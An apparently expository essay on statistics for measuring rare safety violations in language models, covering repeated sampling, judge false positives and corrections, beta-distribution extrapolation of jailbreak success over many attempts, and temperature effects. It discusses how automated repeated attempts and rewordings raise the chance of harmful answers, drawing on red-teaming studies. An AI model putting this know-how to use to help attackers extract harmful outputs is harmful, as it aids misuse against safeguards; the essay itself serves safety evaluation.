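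Language models are much cheaper to test than cars. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) puts the cost of generating and judging 11,250 outputs at about $0.95 per model. At that price, three million outputs would cost about $250 and 96 million about $8,100. Long answers from the largest models would cost many times more. For a small model, though, the judge's errors may well be a more serious obstacle than the budget.

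### New queries or repeated ones

The calculations so far assume one output per query. Evaluators often sample several, which changes the error. If an evaluator samples k outputs to one query, the share of violations among them has a variance of p(x)(1 − p(x))/k around the true p(x). The true p(x) also varies from query to query, with variance Var(p). Averaging over m randomly chosen queries gives

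Var(μ̂) = Var(p)/m + E[p(1 − p)]/(mk)

where μ̂ is the estimated mean rate. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) derives the same split for benchmarks in general and calls the two parts between-prompt and within-prompt variance.

For a fixed total of mk outputs, the second term is the same however the evaluator divides them among queries. The first term shrinks only if m grows. An evaluator who wants to estimate μ and can get new queries without extra effort should therefore sample each query once.

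Models A and B from the previous section are the two extremes. Model A has a p(x) of 0.0001 for every query, so Var(p) is zero and it doesn't matter how the samples are divided between new queries and repeats. Model B always fails on one query in 10,000, so the second term is zero and repeated samples add nothing. If an evaluator samples 1,000 queries 10 times each instead of 10,000 queries once, the chance of finding a violation stays at 63% for model A but falls from 63% to 9.5% for model B.

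If 1,000 queries with 10 samples each produce no violations, applying the rule of three to all 10,000 samples gives an upper bound of 3/10,000, which is valid for model A but far too low for model B. Without knowing how p(x) varies, the evaluator can safely claim only 3/m, or 3/1,000, because a query is never more likely to produce no violations in k samples than in one.

It helps to rewrite the variance as

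Var(μ̂) = [μ(1 − μ)/(mk)] × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

where ρ = Var(p)/(μ(1 − μ)). The first bracket is the variance for mk different queries, and the second is the penalty for repetition. The value of ρ is 0 for model A and 1 for model B.

An analyst who treats repeated outputs as independent leaves out this penalty, so the error bars are too narrow. The same problem arises when several test questions concern one passage or reword one request. The standard remedy is a clustered standard error. When every query has the same number of samples, the analyst can average the results for each query and calculate the standard error from those m averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found clustered standard errors more than three times the naive ones on popular benchmarks, which is equivalent to losing about eight-ninths of the data. It recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the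 number of questions. Clustering doesn't help when a sample contains no violations, because the query averages are all zero and so is the standard error.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) provides data for estimating ρ for real models. Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark of risky requests based on regulations and company policies, through two small models at a temperature of 0.2. They first sampled five outputs per prompt, then 150 more in a separate run.

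| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate, 5 samples | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Violation rate, 150 samples | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a violation in 5 samples | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a violation in 150 samples | 1,554 | 290 |

The mean rates barely changed, while the number of failing prompts doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. A beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, gives a ρ of about 0.63 when fitted to Qwen's results at five samples. The fit seems reasonable, since it predicts that 26% of prompts would fail at least once in 150 samples, and 27% did.

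With that ρ, the 28,470 outputs in the five-sample run estimate μ about as precisely as 8,100 outputs from different prompts would. The 854,100 outputs in the longer run are equivalent to only about 9,000, so thirty times as much sampling increases the effective sample size by about 11%. This applies if the prompts represent a larger population of similar requests. If the evaluator cares only about these 5,694 prompts, the between-prompt term disappears and repeated sampling reduces the error.

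### When repeated samples are worth buying

New queries are not always free. An expert may have to write them, or the evaluator may have to remove personal information from real conversations. If a new query costs c times as much as generating and judging one more output, the variance for a given total cost is lowest at

k = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ)

For a ρ of 0.63 and a c of 100, this comes to about eight samples per query. If c is 1, the evaluator should take only one.

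Two recent papers on general benchmarks take the same approach when questions are limited. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) tests a design that covers every task once before repeating any. With 1,100 outputs for 880 programming tasks, that gives 880 first attempts and 220 repeats. The comparison method draws 1,100 outputs at random from a pool of five recorded attempts per task, which would leave out roughly 24% of the tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that differences between questions account for most of the variance on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Its method uses all the available questions before varying the prompt wording, which roughly halves the error of the standard approach at large budgets.

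Repeated samples are essential for estimating p(x) or anything that depends on how p(x) varies, such as the difference between models A and B. A developer also needs them to list the prompts on which a model sometimes fails and fix the failures.

Broadwater and Broadwater tried to make such a list with fewer samples. For Qwen, 4,923 prompts produced no violations in the first five samples, but 790 of them (16%) produced at least one in the longer run. For Gemma, 214 out of 5,610 did (3.8%). The researchers trained a classifier on the five-sample results to predict which prompts would fail, using numerical representations of each prompt's meaning and simple features of its text. They tested it only on kinds of request that were not in its training data.

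Of the tenth of Qwen's apparently clean prompts that the classifier ranked riskiest, 41% failed in the longer run. Sampling only that tenth would have found 25.4% of the hidden failures, compared with 10% for a random tenth. The same approach would have found 18.7% for Gemma. A much simpler method, which ranked prompts by similarity to the five nearest prompts with known failures, did almost as well for Qwen, finding 24% of the hidden failures.

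This is a useful way to spend a limited budget, but about 75% of Qwen's hidden failures and 81% of Gemma's were outside the top tenth, which is why Broadwater and Broadwater warn against treating a low score as evidence of safety. The violation rate among the selected prompts also doesn't estimate μ, because they were chosen for being risky. I would therefore divide a budget into two stages. The first would sample one output for each of as many queries as possible, to estimate μ. The second would sample repeatedly from a smaller number of queries, some chosen at random to measure variation and some by predicted risk to find failures.

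### When most flags are false

All of this assumes that the judge is right. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real violations that it flags, and let f be its false-positive rate, the share of safe outputs that it flags. The share of all outputs flagged, r, is then

r = sμ + f(1 − μ)

Suppose the true violation rate is one in 100,000, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of one in 1,000. In a million outputs, the judge flags nine of the ten violations and about 1,000 safe outputs. Fewer than 1% of the flagged outputs are violations, and the measured rate is about 100 times the true rate.

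Doctors face the same problem when they screen for rare diseases. *The First Positive* considers a condition that affects one person in 250,000 and a test that gave no false positives in 13,000 trials. That result is compatible with a false-positive rate of zero, in which case everyone who tests positive has the condition, but also with a rate of one in 13,000, in which case only 4.9% of them do.

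Repeated sampling makes false positives more damaging. If a judge has a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one of 1,000 samples for 63% of safe queries. If its errors always fall on the same 0.1% of queries, it will wrongly flag only those queries. Models A and B differ in the same way, but in their own mistakes rather than the judge's.

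Judge error affects how far we can trust the studies of repeated sampling. If the judge had an independent false-positive rate of about one in 51,000, a perfectly safe model would match the 17.9% that Angell and colleagues measured for Olmo-3-7B with 10,000 samples per request. Ruling out such a rate would take about 150,000 safe outputs with no wrong flags. Gemma's 214 hidden failures could similarly all come from a false-positive rate of about one in 3,900. I doubt that judge error explains everything in either study, but it's hard to say how much it explains unless people read the flagged outputs.

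Measured error rates for safety judges are usually far higher than these. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, compared its judge's labels with human labels on 500 responses. The judge flagged 43 of the 314 responses that humans called safe (14%) and missed three of the 186 they called unsafe (1.6%). Many of the wrong flags were on harmless responses about sensitive topics, so the errors probably do cluster by query. *SARSteer* concludes that its reported rates are upper bounds, but this conclusion doesn't carry over to other judges. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar all missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, with a ratio of up to twenty to one for Fanar.

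Error rates also depend on what the judge reads. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges recognise explicit harms, such as violence, better than bad advice in regulated fields, such as finance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that judges validated on one model's outputs are less reliable on another's, and that their scores for individual responses track human ratings poorly.

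### Correcting for the judge

If s and f are known, an evaluator can solve the equation for r to recover the true rate:

μ = (r − f)/(s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on disease prevalence. In the example above, r is 0.0010090, and the formula returns one in 100,000.

In practice evaluators have to estimate s and f from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both humans and the judge have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this extra uncertainty. With n judged outputs, and with m₀ safe outputs and m₁ violations in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

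[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − μ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + μ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

Judging more outputs reduces only the first term. For common failures, the other two are manageable. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 calibration labels are enough for an interval narrower than ten percentage points. For rare violations, the middle term is a severe problem because any error in f is large compared with μ. In the example with a true rate of one in 100,000, reducing the relative error to 50% would take about 50 million human-labelled safe outputs, so many that a developer who had them would hardly need the judge.

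Lee and colleagues also show how to divide the calibration labels. They label a small pilot sample of each type, then add more labels where the uncertainty is greater. In the same example, the best division would be about 10,000 safe outputs for every violation, whereas calibration sets are usually much more balanced. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a judge that decides whether two comments on a scientific paper make the same point. Its 164 calibration pairs give a false-positive rate of 3 in 94, with an exact 95% interval from under 1% to about 9%. That much uncertainty might be acceptable for estimating a share of 30%, but it makes the calibration almost useless for estimating a share of one in 1,000.

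The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the calibration set and the test. Broadwater and Broadwater's human check shows what happens when they differ. One of them labelled 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 80%. Their reported precision of 81.1% and recall of 76.0% imply that the judge flagged 17 of the 104 responses the human called safe, a false-positive rate of 16%. In the main run, the judge flagged only 7.5% of all Qwen's outputs. With these numbers, the formula gives Qwen a violation rate of −15%, so the checked responses must have included a much larger share of difficult cases than the full run.

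*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the same assumption when evaluators compare two models. Fiedler summarises a judge by J = s − f and shows that using one calibration for both models creates a bias proportional to 1/J. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Sharing the calibration could make the worse model appear better, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. Fiedler recommends checking J separately for each model. However, a high J is not enough when violations are rare, since more than 99% of the flags from the judge in the earlier example are false despite its J of 0.899.

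More elaborate methods help somewhat, but not nearly enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and keeps the error rates within ranges that the human labels support. This reduces the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, or about 30% when the method treats outputs differently according to the judge's confidence. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses an imperfect judge to certify that the rate of unsafe responses is below a chosen threshold, but it tests only thresholds of 1% and above.

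### Human review and the definition of failure

A more practical approach to rare violations is to have people read every flagged output, about 1,000 per million in the example. This would remove the false positives if the reviewers made no mistakes. But if they wrongly confirm 5% of the false flags, they will report about 50 false violations alongside at most nine real ones. Requiring a second reviewer to confirm each violation would cut the 50 to two or three if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent.

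Reviewing flagged outputs also can't show what the judge missed. In the example, the judge misses one violation per million outputs, so a random check of 3,000 unflagged outputs would almost certainly find nothing. By the rule of three, that result would rule out only missed-violation rates above one in 1,000, which is 100 times the true rate of violations.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 test conversations, but an automated check had flagged nothing. This was partly because the developers had connected the final pass-or-fail check only to crashes and a few fixed rules, even though the language model judge had often noted suspected bugs. When a check flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives zero or a negative number, so it can't recover the true rate.

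The human reviewers in the same study also made mistakes. In a later batch they raised 147 suspected issues, of which a second stage of review confirmed 85 and explicitly rejected 22. Broadwater and Broadwater's annotator agreed with the judge on 74% of responses in an earlier check and 80% after training on the rubric. The annotator was highly confident in 199 of the 200 later labels, so confidence did not help identify the doubtful ones. Lee and colleagues avoid these problems by assuming that humans agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements.

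Some disagreements are about what counts as a violation. For example, Broadwater's stress-testing study sampled 100 outputs for each of 90 risky prompts from Gemma 3n E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at a temperature of zero. A judge based on GPT-4o-mini sorted the outputs into categories, and Broadwater calculated the failure rate under three definitions.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
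|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content only | 5.36% | 1.26% | 4.25 |
| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19.50% | 1.72% | 11.37 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19.50% | 7.82% | 2.49 |

Gemma often failed to refuse clearly, so adding unclear refusals to the definition raised its rate much more than GPT-OSS's. Adding gibberish raised only GPT-OSS's rate, because Gemma never produced any. Gemma's estimated rate is higher under all three definitions, but by a factor that ranges from two and a half to more than eleven.

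The middle definition also depends heavily on one instruction to the judge. If a request has harmful intent, the judge must mark any answer without an explicit refusal as a failure, even if the answer is safe and ethical. A developer worried about dangerous instructions would probably prefer the first definition, and a company running a customer service bot might also care about gibberish. Broadwater checked 100 randomly chosen labels by hand but reports no error rates from that check. Broadwater recommends also checking cases near the boundary between a safe answer and an unclear refusal.

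Broadwater presents the study as evidence that repeated sampling exposes differences that a shallow test misses. With three samples per prompt, the two models had similar safety scores, 0.978 for Gemma and 0.989 for GPT-OSS. But the labels from the longer run imply a score of about 0.88 for Gemma under the study's scoring rule, which gives half marks for an unclear refusal. Taking more samples of the same prompts at the same temperature doesn't change the expected average, and the gap is too large to be sampling noise. The gap seems more likely to come from a difference in how the two runs were generated or scored than from the number of samples.

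## How does risk grow when the same request is sampled many times?

All five models that Angell and colleagues tested looked much less safe under repeated sampling. The table shows the share of the 313 requests that produced at least one harmful answer, first under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and then with 10,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
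|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of answers, so repetition may not explain the whole increase. The figures in the right-hand column would also keep rising with more samples. Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer to about 82% of the requests, but by the rule of three, each of those requests could still have a p(x) of up to 3 in 10,000.

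Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied under greedy decoding. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples, and at 10,000 Llama-3.1-8B's rate was ten percentage points higher. A developer who stopped at 100 samples per request would have picked Llama-3.1-8B as the safer model.

The size of the increase also depends on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* sampled 100 answers to each of 50 unmodified requests from Llama 2-7B at a temperature of 0.8. The any-violation rate was 100% when the judge was a check for refusal phrases, and 50% when it was a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. With one answer per request, the rate was 0% under both judges. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and a phrase check counts such answers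 as violations if they contain no refusal phrase.

### Estimating the rate from n samples

Suppose an evaluator has n outputs to one query, of which c are violations, and wants the chance of at least one violation in k outputs. Chen and colleagues estimate it with

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k outputs that contain no violation. With three violations in 200 outputs and a k of 100, it equals (100 × 99 × 98)/(200 × 199 × 198), or 12.3%, so the estimated chance of a violation is 87.7%.

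The estimator, the share of groups of k outputs that contain a violation, is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated experiments. This is because any group chosen without looking at the labels is itself a sample of k independent outputs. The evaluator needs n to be at least k, because 200 outputs contain no groups of 300. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem and reported results for k up to 100.

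Putting the observed share of violations into the usual formula gives the estimate 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. This can be computed for any k, but it is too low on average, by Jensen's inequality. In the example it gives 77.9%. The bias becomes severe when k is much larger than n. If p(x) is 0.001, the true chance of at least one violation in 1,000 outputs is 63%. An evaluator with only 100 outputs will see no violations about 90% of the time and estimate the chance as zero. The rest of the time, the estimate will be almost exactly 100%, so the average estimate is a little under 10%.

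### Extrapolating with a beta distribution

To predict the rate at a k larger than n, an evaluator has to assume something about the queries that have not failed yet. Feng and colleagues assume that p(x) follows a beta distribution across queries, with a density proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

The parameter α controls how many queries have p(x) close to 0, and β controls how many have p(x) close to 1. A smaller α puts more queries near 0. The mean violation rate is α/(α + β).

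A query with violation probability p produces no violations in N samples with probability (1 − p)^N. Multiplying this by the beta density only raises the exponent of (1 − p) by N, so the average over queries has an exact form:

E[(1 − p)^N] = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractional numbers. When N is large, the second ratio is close to N^(−α), which leaves

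any-violation rate at N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

The evaluator finds α and β by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed counts of violations most probable. Zero violations in 100 samples is weak evidence about p(x), and fitting the counts directly accounts for that. Fitting a beta distribution to the shares c/n would instead treat a share of zero as a known probability of zero.

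The constant in front of N^(−α) depends on both parameters, but an evaluator who has already measured the rate at n can cancel it. Writing the formula for n and for N and dividing one by the other gives what Feng and colleagues call the anchored estimator:

rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose 50% of requests produce a violation within 100 samples and α is 0.4. Since (100/1,000)^0.4 is about 0.40, the share of requests without a violation should shrink from 50% to about 20% at 1,000 samples, which makes the predicted violation rate 80%. At 10,000 samples it would be 92%. If every request had the same p(x), a rate of 50% at 100 samples would imply 99.9% at 1,000, so most of the slowdown comes from variation between requests. The prediction is moderately sensitive to α. At 1,000 samples, it would be 75% with an α of 0.3 and 84% with an α of 0.5.

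Feng and colleagues tested the anchored estimator on 159 harmful requests, using every combination of three attack methods, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then used a random 100 attempts to predict the rate at 1,000. The mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the estimate that plugs in c/n.

This is a large improvement, but the predictions still tend to understate the risk. They were too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two. In the worst case, the prediction was 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. The test also extrapolated only by a factor of ten, and an attacker with an automated script could sample the request many more times than that.

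The method doesn't need many samples per request. With about 8,000 attempts in total, the mean error was 2.15 points when the researchers made 50 attempts on each of 159 requests and 2.27 points when they made 200 attempts on each of 40 requests. With about 800 attempts in total, making ten on each of 80 requests worked slightly better than making five on each of 159.

### A small α means slow growth

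Feng and colleagues also turn the anchored formula around to ask how many attempts it takes to reach a target rate τ:

N = n × [(1 − rate at n)/(1 − τ)]^(1/α)

Their formula implies that more attempts are needed when α is smaller, which contradicts their comment that when α is small, risk grows rapidly and the number of attempts needed can be surprisingly modest. The quantity in brackets is greater than 1 for any target above the current rate, and a smaller α raises it to a larger power, 1/α. Starting from 50% at 100 attempts, reaching 95% takes about 1,800 attempts if α is 0.8, about 32,000 if α is 0.4, and ten million if α is 0.2.

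Their measurements agree with the formula. The next table shows the fitted parameters for the three attack methods against GPT-4.1-mini, as scored by one of the judges. The third column is α/(α + β), the single-attempt success rate implied by the fit.

| α | β | Implied rate at 1 attempt | Measured rate at 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 75.2% |
| 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 92.6% |
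| 0.99 | 3.94 | 20% | 99.97% |

The method with the smallest α has the highest success rate on a single attempt and the lowest at 1,000 attempts. It succeeds often on some requests and almost never on many others, so repetition helps it less. The comment about small α therefore looks like a mistake, but it doesn't affect the predictions, which use the formula. For three combinations, the formula predicted that a 95% success rate would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true figures were 484, 320 and 223.

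The table also shows why rankings reverse as k grows. The mean of p(x) determines the rate at one attempt, while the number of requests with a very small p(x) determines the rate at large k, and a model or attack can do well on one and badly on the other. Under the exact beta formula, the curves for the first two methods cross at about nine attempts. In Feng and colleagues' measurements, they had crossed by 15.

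Some published reversals in ranking may not be due to the number of samples alone. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, one attack method led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings and trailed it by 50 under new ones. The new settings changed both the number of responses each method could use and how one of them organised its search, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the reversal.

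### Why the curves follow power laws

In a power law, one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed power, as with N^(−α) above. Before anyone had explained this pattern, Brown and colleagues (2024) found it in language models' repeated attempts at mathematical problems, and Hughes and colleagues (2024) found it in repeated attacks on models that accept text, images and audio. In both cases, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. When the success rate is close to 1, this negative logarithm roughly equals the share of requests without a success.

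The pattern is puzzling because no individual request follows it. For a fixed p(x), the chance of no success falls exponentially with the number of attempts, much faster than any power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) plotted the earlier studies' data one request at a time and found the expected exponential curves.

Their explanation is that the average mixes requests that fall at very different speeds. After k attempts, nearly all requests with a p(x) well above 1/k have succeeded, so the ones left are mostly those below about 1/k. The shape of the average curve therefore depends on how many requests have such small probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of p(x) near zero is approximately C × p^(b−1), then for large k

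−log(average success rate) ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only if the density has this form. A beta distribution has such a density, with b equal to α. Substituting its constant for C gives Γ(α + β)/Γ(β), the same factor as in Feng and colleagues' formula.

This result also implies that the power law should fail when no request has a p(x) close to zero. If every p(x) were at least 0.01, for example, the share of requests without a success would shrink by at least 1% with each attempt, and the curve would approach 100% exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues point to Llama 3 8B, whose success rate under attack rose faster than any power law. Attackers had succeeded on every request within the sampling budget, so the data contained no extremely resistant requests to slow the curve.

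A new set of requests may not have the density near zero that produces a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws have been common so far because benchmark designers deliberately include a spread of difficulty and because researchers are more likely to notice and publish a striking pattern. Both explanations are conjectures, but they are good reasons to check the fit on each new test set.

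### Better predictions from small budgets

The simplest way to use a power law is to plot the measured rates on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works poorly. Ordinary regression assumes independent errors of equal size, but the rates at different k come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and some rates are much noisier than others. The power law may also apply only at values of k larger than the evaluator can measure. In the paper's tests, the extended line often predicted success rates above 100%.

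Kazdan and colleagues, like Feng and colleagues, fit a beta distribution to the counts. They had records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in mathematics, programming and attacks on models, and used a small subset of these records to predict success rates for k between 10 and 1,000. Their predictions were more accurate than those from straight lines or from Schaeffer and colleagues' method, which also fits a distribution but first sorts the observed success rates into bins. The binned method consistently underestimated success rates at large k.

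The two papers differ on whether the model needs an extra parameter to cap p(x). Schaeffer and colleagues found that it did, because the highest single-attempt success rate in many of their datasets was only about 0.01 or 0.1. Kazdan and colleagues later found that the cap did not improve predictions. This may be because an ordinary beta distribution with a large β already puts very little weight on high probabilities.

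Kazdan and colleagues also change where the samples go. Their procedure always samples next from the request with the fewest successes so far, and among ties from the one with the fewest attempts. They support this with a calculation for a simpler estimator, in which the best number of samples for a request is proportional to

√(p × (1 − p)^(2k−1))

To predict the failure rate at k attempts, an evaluator should concentrate on requests whose probability of failing on a single attempt, p(x), is near 1/(2k). For 1,000 attempts, these are requests that fail about once in 2,000 attempts. Requests that fail half the time will certainly fail within 1,000 attempts, and requests that fail once in a billion almost certainly won't, so more precise estimates for either would hardly change the prediction. The evaluator doesn't know p(x) in advance, so the formula is only a guide.

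In simulations, this way of choosing requests helped most when a few requests were much harder than the rest. On the real datasets, the researchers had trouble separating its benefit from that of the better fit. They also could not resolve success probabilities below one in 10,000. They note that leading AI companies need predictions for values of k several orders of magnitude higher than those they tested.

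### Requests that never fail

Under a beta distribution, every request has some chance of failing, so the any-violation rate always approaches 100% as N grows. Some requests may never fail, for example because a separate filter blocks every harmful answer. Feng and colleagues extend the model by letting a fraction π of requests have a p(x) of exactly zero:

rate at N ≈ (1 − π) × {1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)}

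The curve then levels off at 1 − π. In the earlier example with a rate of 50% at 100 samples, if 30% of requests can never fail and α is 0.4 for the rest, the rate at 1,000 samples would be 62% instead of 80%, and it would never exceed 70%.

With 100 samples per request, an evaluator can't easily distinguish a request with a p(x) of zero from one with a p(x) of 0.0001, because both will almost always produce 100 clean outputs. Only the assumed shape of the distribution separates them. Feng and colleagues checked that shape with goodness-of-fit tests, and nine of the 12 combinations passed. A pass supports that shape for requests that fail often enough to show up in the data, but it is much weaker evidence about the rarer failures that determine the rate at very large N. More data would not necessarily fix this. Kazdan and colleagues note that even with unlimited sampling, their predictions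 need not converge to the truth if the real distribution isn't a beta.

For some requests, p(x) is practically zero. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would respond harmfully to one request with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹², without having to sample until a harmful response appeared. A person would have to repeat that request about 140 billion times to have an even chance of getting one.

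### Attempts that are not independent

All of these formulas assume that every attempt is a fresh draw with the same p(x). This assumption clearly fails if the software returns one fixed answer to each input, because asking 1,000 times is then the same as asking once. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which this happened but was not obvious, because every stored answer was a genuine model response. The study recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.

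Real users also learn from earlier answers. Someone who receives a refusal may change the wording or continue the conversation, and each change can raise or lower the chance of a harmful answer. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such cases from their method because the probability is no longer fixed. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, with no deliberate attack, and the estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For the Phi-4 request above, the riskiest rewording had a probability of 0.0015, so a user would need about 460 attempts for an even chance of a harmful answer.

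A curve for one fixed wording can therefore greatly underestimate the risk from a persistent person. It can also overestimate that risk if the provider limits how often people can ask or suspends accounts after repeated harmful requests.

### Who asks 10,000 times?

The any-violation rate at k fits a user who wants one harmful answer, can easily ask k times, and loses nothing when an attempt fails. The clearest example is an attacker with an automated script. For that user, the mean violation rate greatly understates the risk, and k should be roughly the number of attempts the attacker can make. Someone who clicks "try again" a few times is a milder case, where a k of five is more realistic than 10,000.

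The attacker also has to recognise a success. This is easy if the goal is an insulting message, but much harder if the answer is a technical procedure that the attacker doesn't understand. Chen and colleagues found a similar difference in programming, where most of the benefit of repetition disappeared without a reliable way to check answers. A version of Codex that they had trained further solved 37.7% of problems with one sample. With 100 samples, it solved 77.5% when automatic tests picked out a working program, but only 44.5% when the researchers picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token.

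Other attackers need a method that works every time, for example to build a product on it. *The Great Pretender* (2026) applies a measure that suits this case, pass^k, which counts an attack as successful only if all k attempts succeed. However, pass^k would badly understate the risk from someone who needs only one answer.

For ordinary users who ask once, the relevant statistic is the mean violation rate, which the any-violation rate at large k barely constrains. Llama-3.1-8B's any-violation rate of 74% at 10,000 samples is compatible with any mean rate on those 313 requests between about 0.013%, if every request had the same p(x), and 74%, if some requests always produced a violation and the others never did.

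## How does sampling temperature change each statistic?

Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers per query at a temperature of 1, but many models run at other temperatures. For example, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that 0.8 is the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. A query that fails once in 10,000 samples at a temperature of 1 may almost never fail at 0.5, while other queries may fail more often at the lower temperature.

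### A single choice between refusing and complying

At each step, a language model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score, zᵢ, called a logit. The software converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature T below 1 widens the gaps between logits, which makes the most likely tokens more likely. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so the software picks the most likely token at every step, which is called greedy decoding.

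Suppose that an answer depends on one choice between a token that begins a refusal and a token that begins a harmful answer. If the harmful token has probability p at T = 1, then at other temperatures it has probability

p(T) = p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

The table applies this formula to three queries.

| Temperature | p = 0.0001 at T = 1 | p = 0.01 at T = 1 | p = 0.6 at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
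| 0.5 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.000002 | 0.0014 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.0022 | 0.045 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.0099 | 0.091 | 0.55 |

Changing the temperature to T divides the logarithm of the odds of a violation, p/(1 − p), by T. The rarest violations have the most extreme odds, so their odds change the most. Halving the temperature makes a violation 10,000 times less likely on the first query and about 100 times less likely on the second, but slightly more likely on the third.

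Lowering the temperature can therefore raise or reduce the mean violation rate. For example, if a model has a p(x) of 0.0001 on 99% of queries and 0.6 on the other 1% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the mean rate from 0.61% to 0.69%. If p(x) on that 1% were 0.4 instead, the mean rate would fall from 0.41% to 0.31%.

With 10,000 samples per query, the any-violation rate falls from 64% to 1% in the first version of this model, even though the mean rate rises. The expected shortfall for the worst 1% of queries rises from 0.6 to 0.69. Temperature doesn't change the order of the queries in this simple model, so each tail quantile changes by the same formula as a single p(x).

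Under greedy decoding, every p(x) becomes 0 or 1, and the mean rate equals the any-violation rate for every k. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that greedy tests systematically underestimate risk because they miss harmful outputs that are possible but not the most likely. Greedy tests do underestimate the risk of rare violations, but they can overestimate the mean rate by counting a query with a p(x) of 0.6 as a certain failure.

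### Choices spread over many tokens

A harmful answer usually depends on more than one token. Suppose it requires ten successive choices, each with a 0.4 probability of going the harmful way at T = 1. The total probability is then about 0.0001, as for the first query in the table. At T = 0.5, it falls only to about 0.000008, roughly 760 times the figure in the table. At T = 2, it rises only to about 0.0003. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) found that the rule p(T) = p(1)^(1/T), which nearly matches the formula above for small p, overstated the effect of temperature in both directions. A corrected rule fitted at T = 1 reduced the error by a factor of 3.7 to 7.5.

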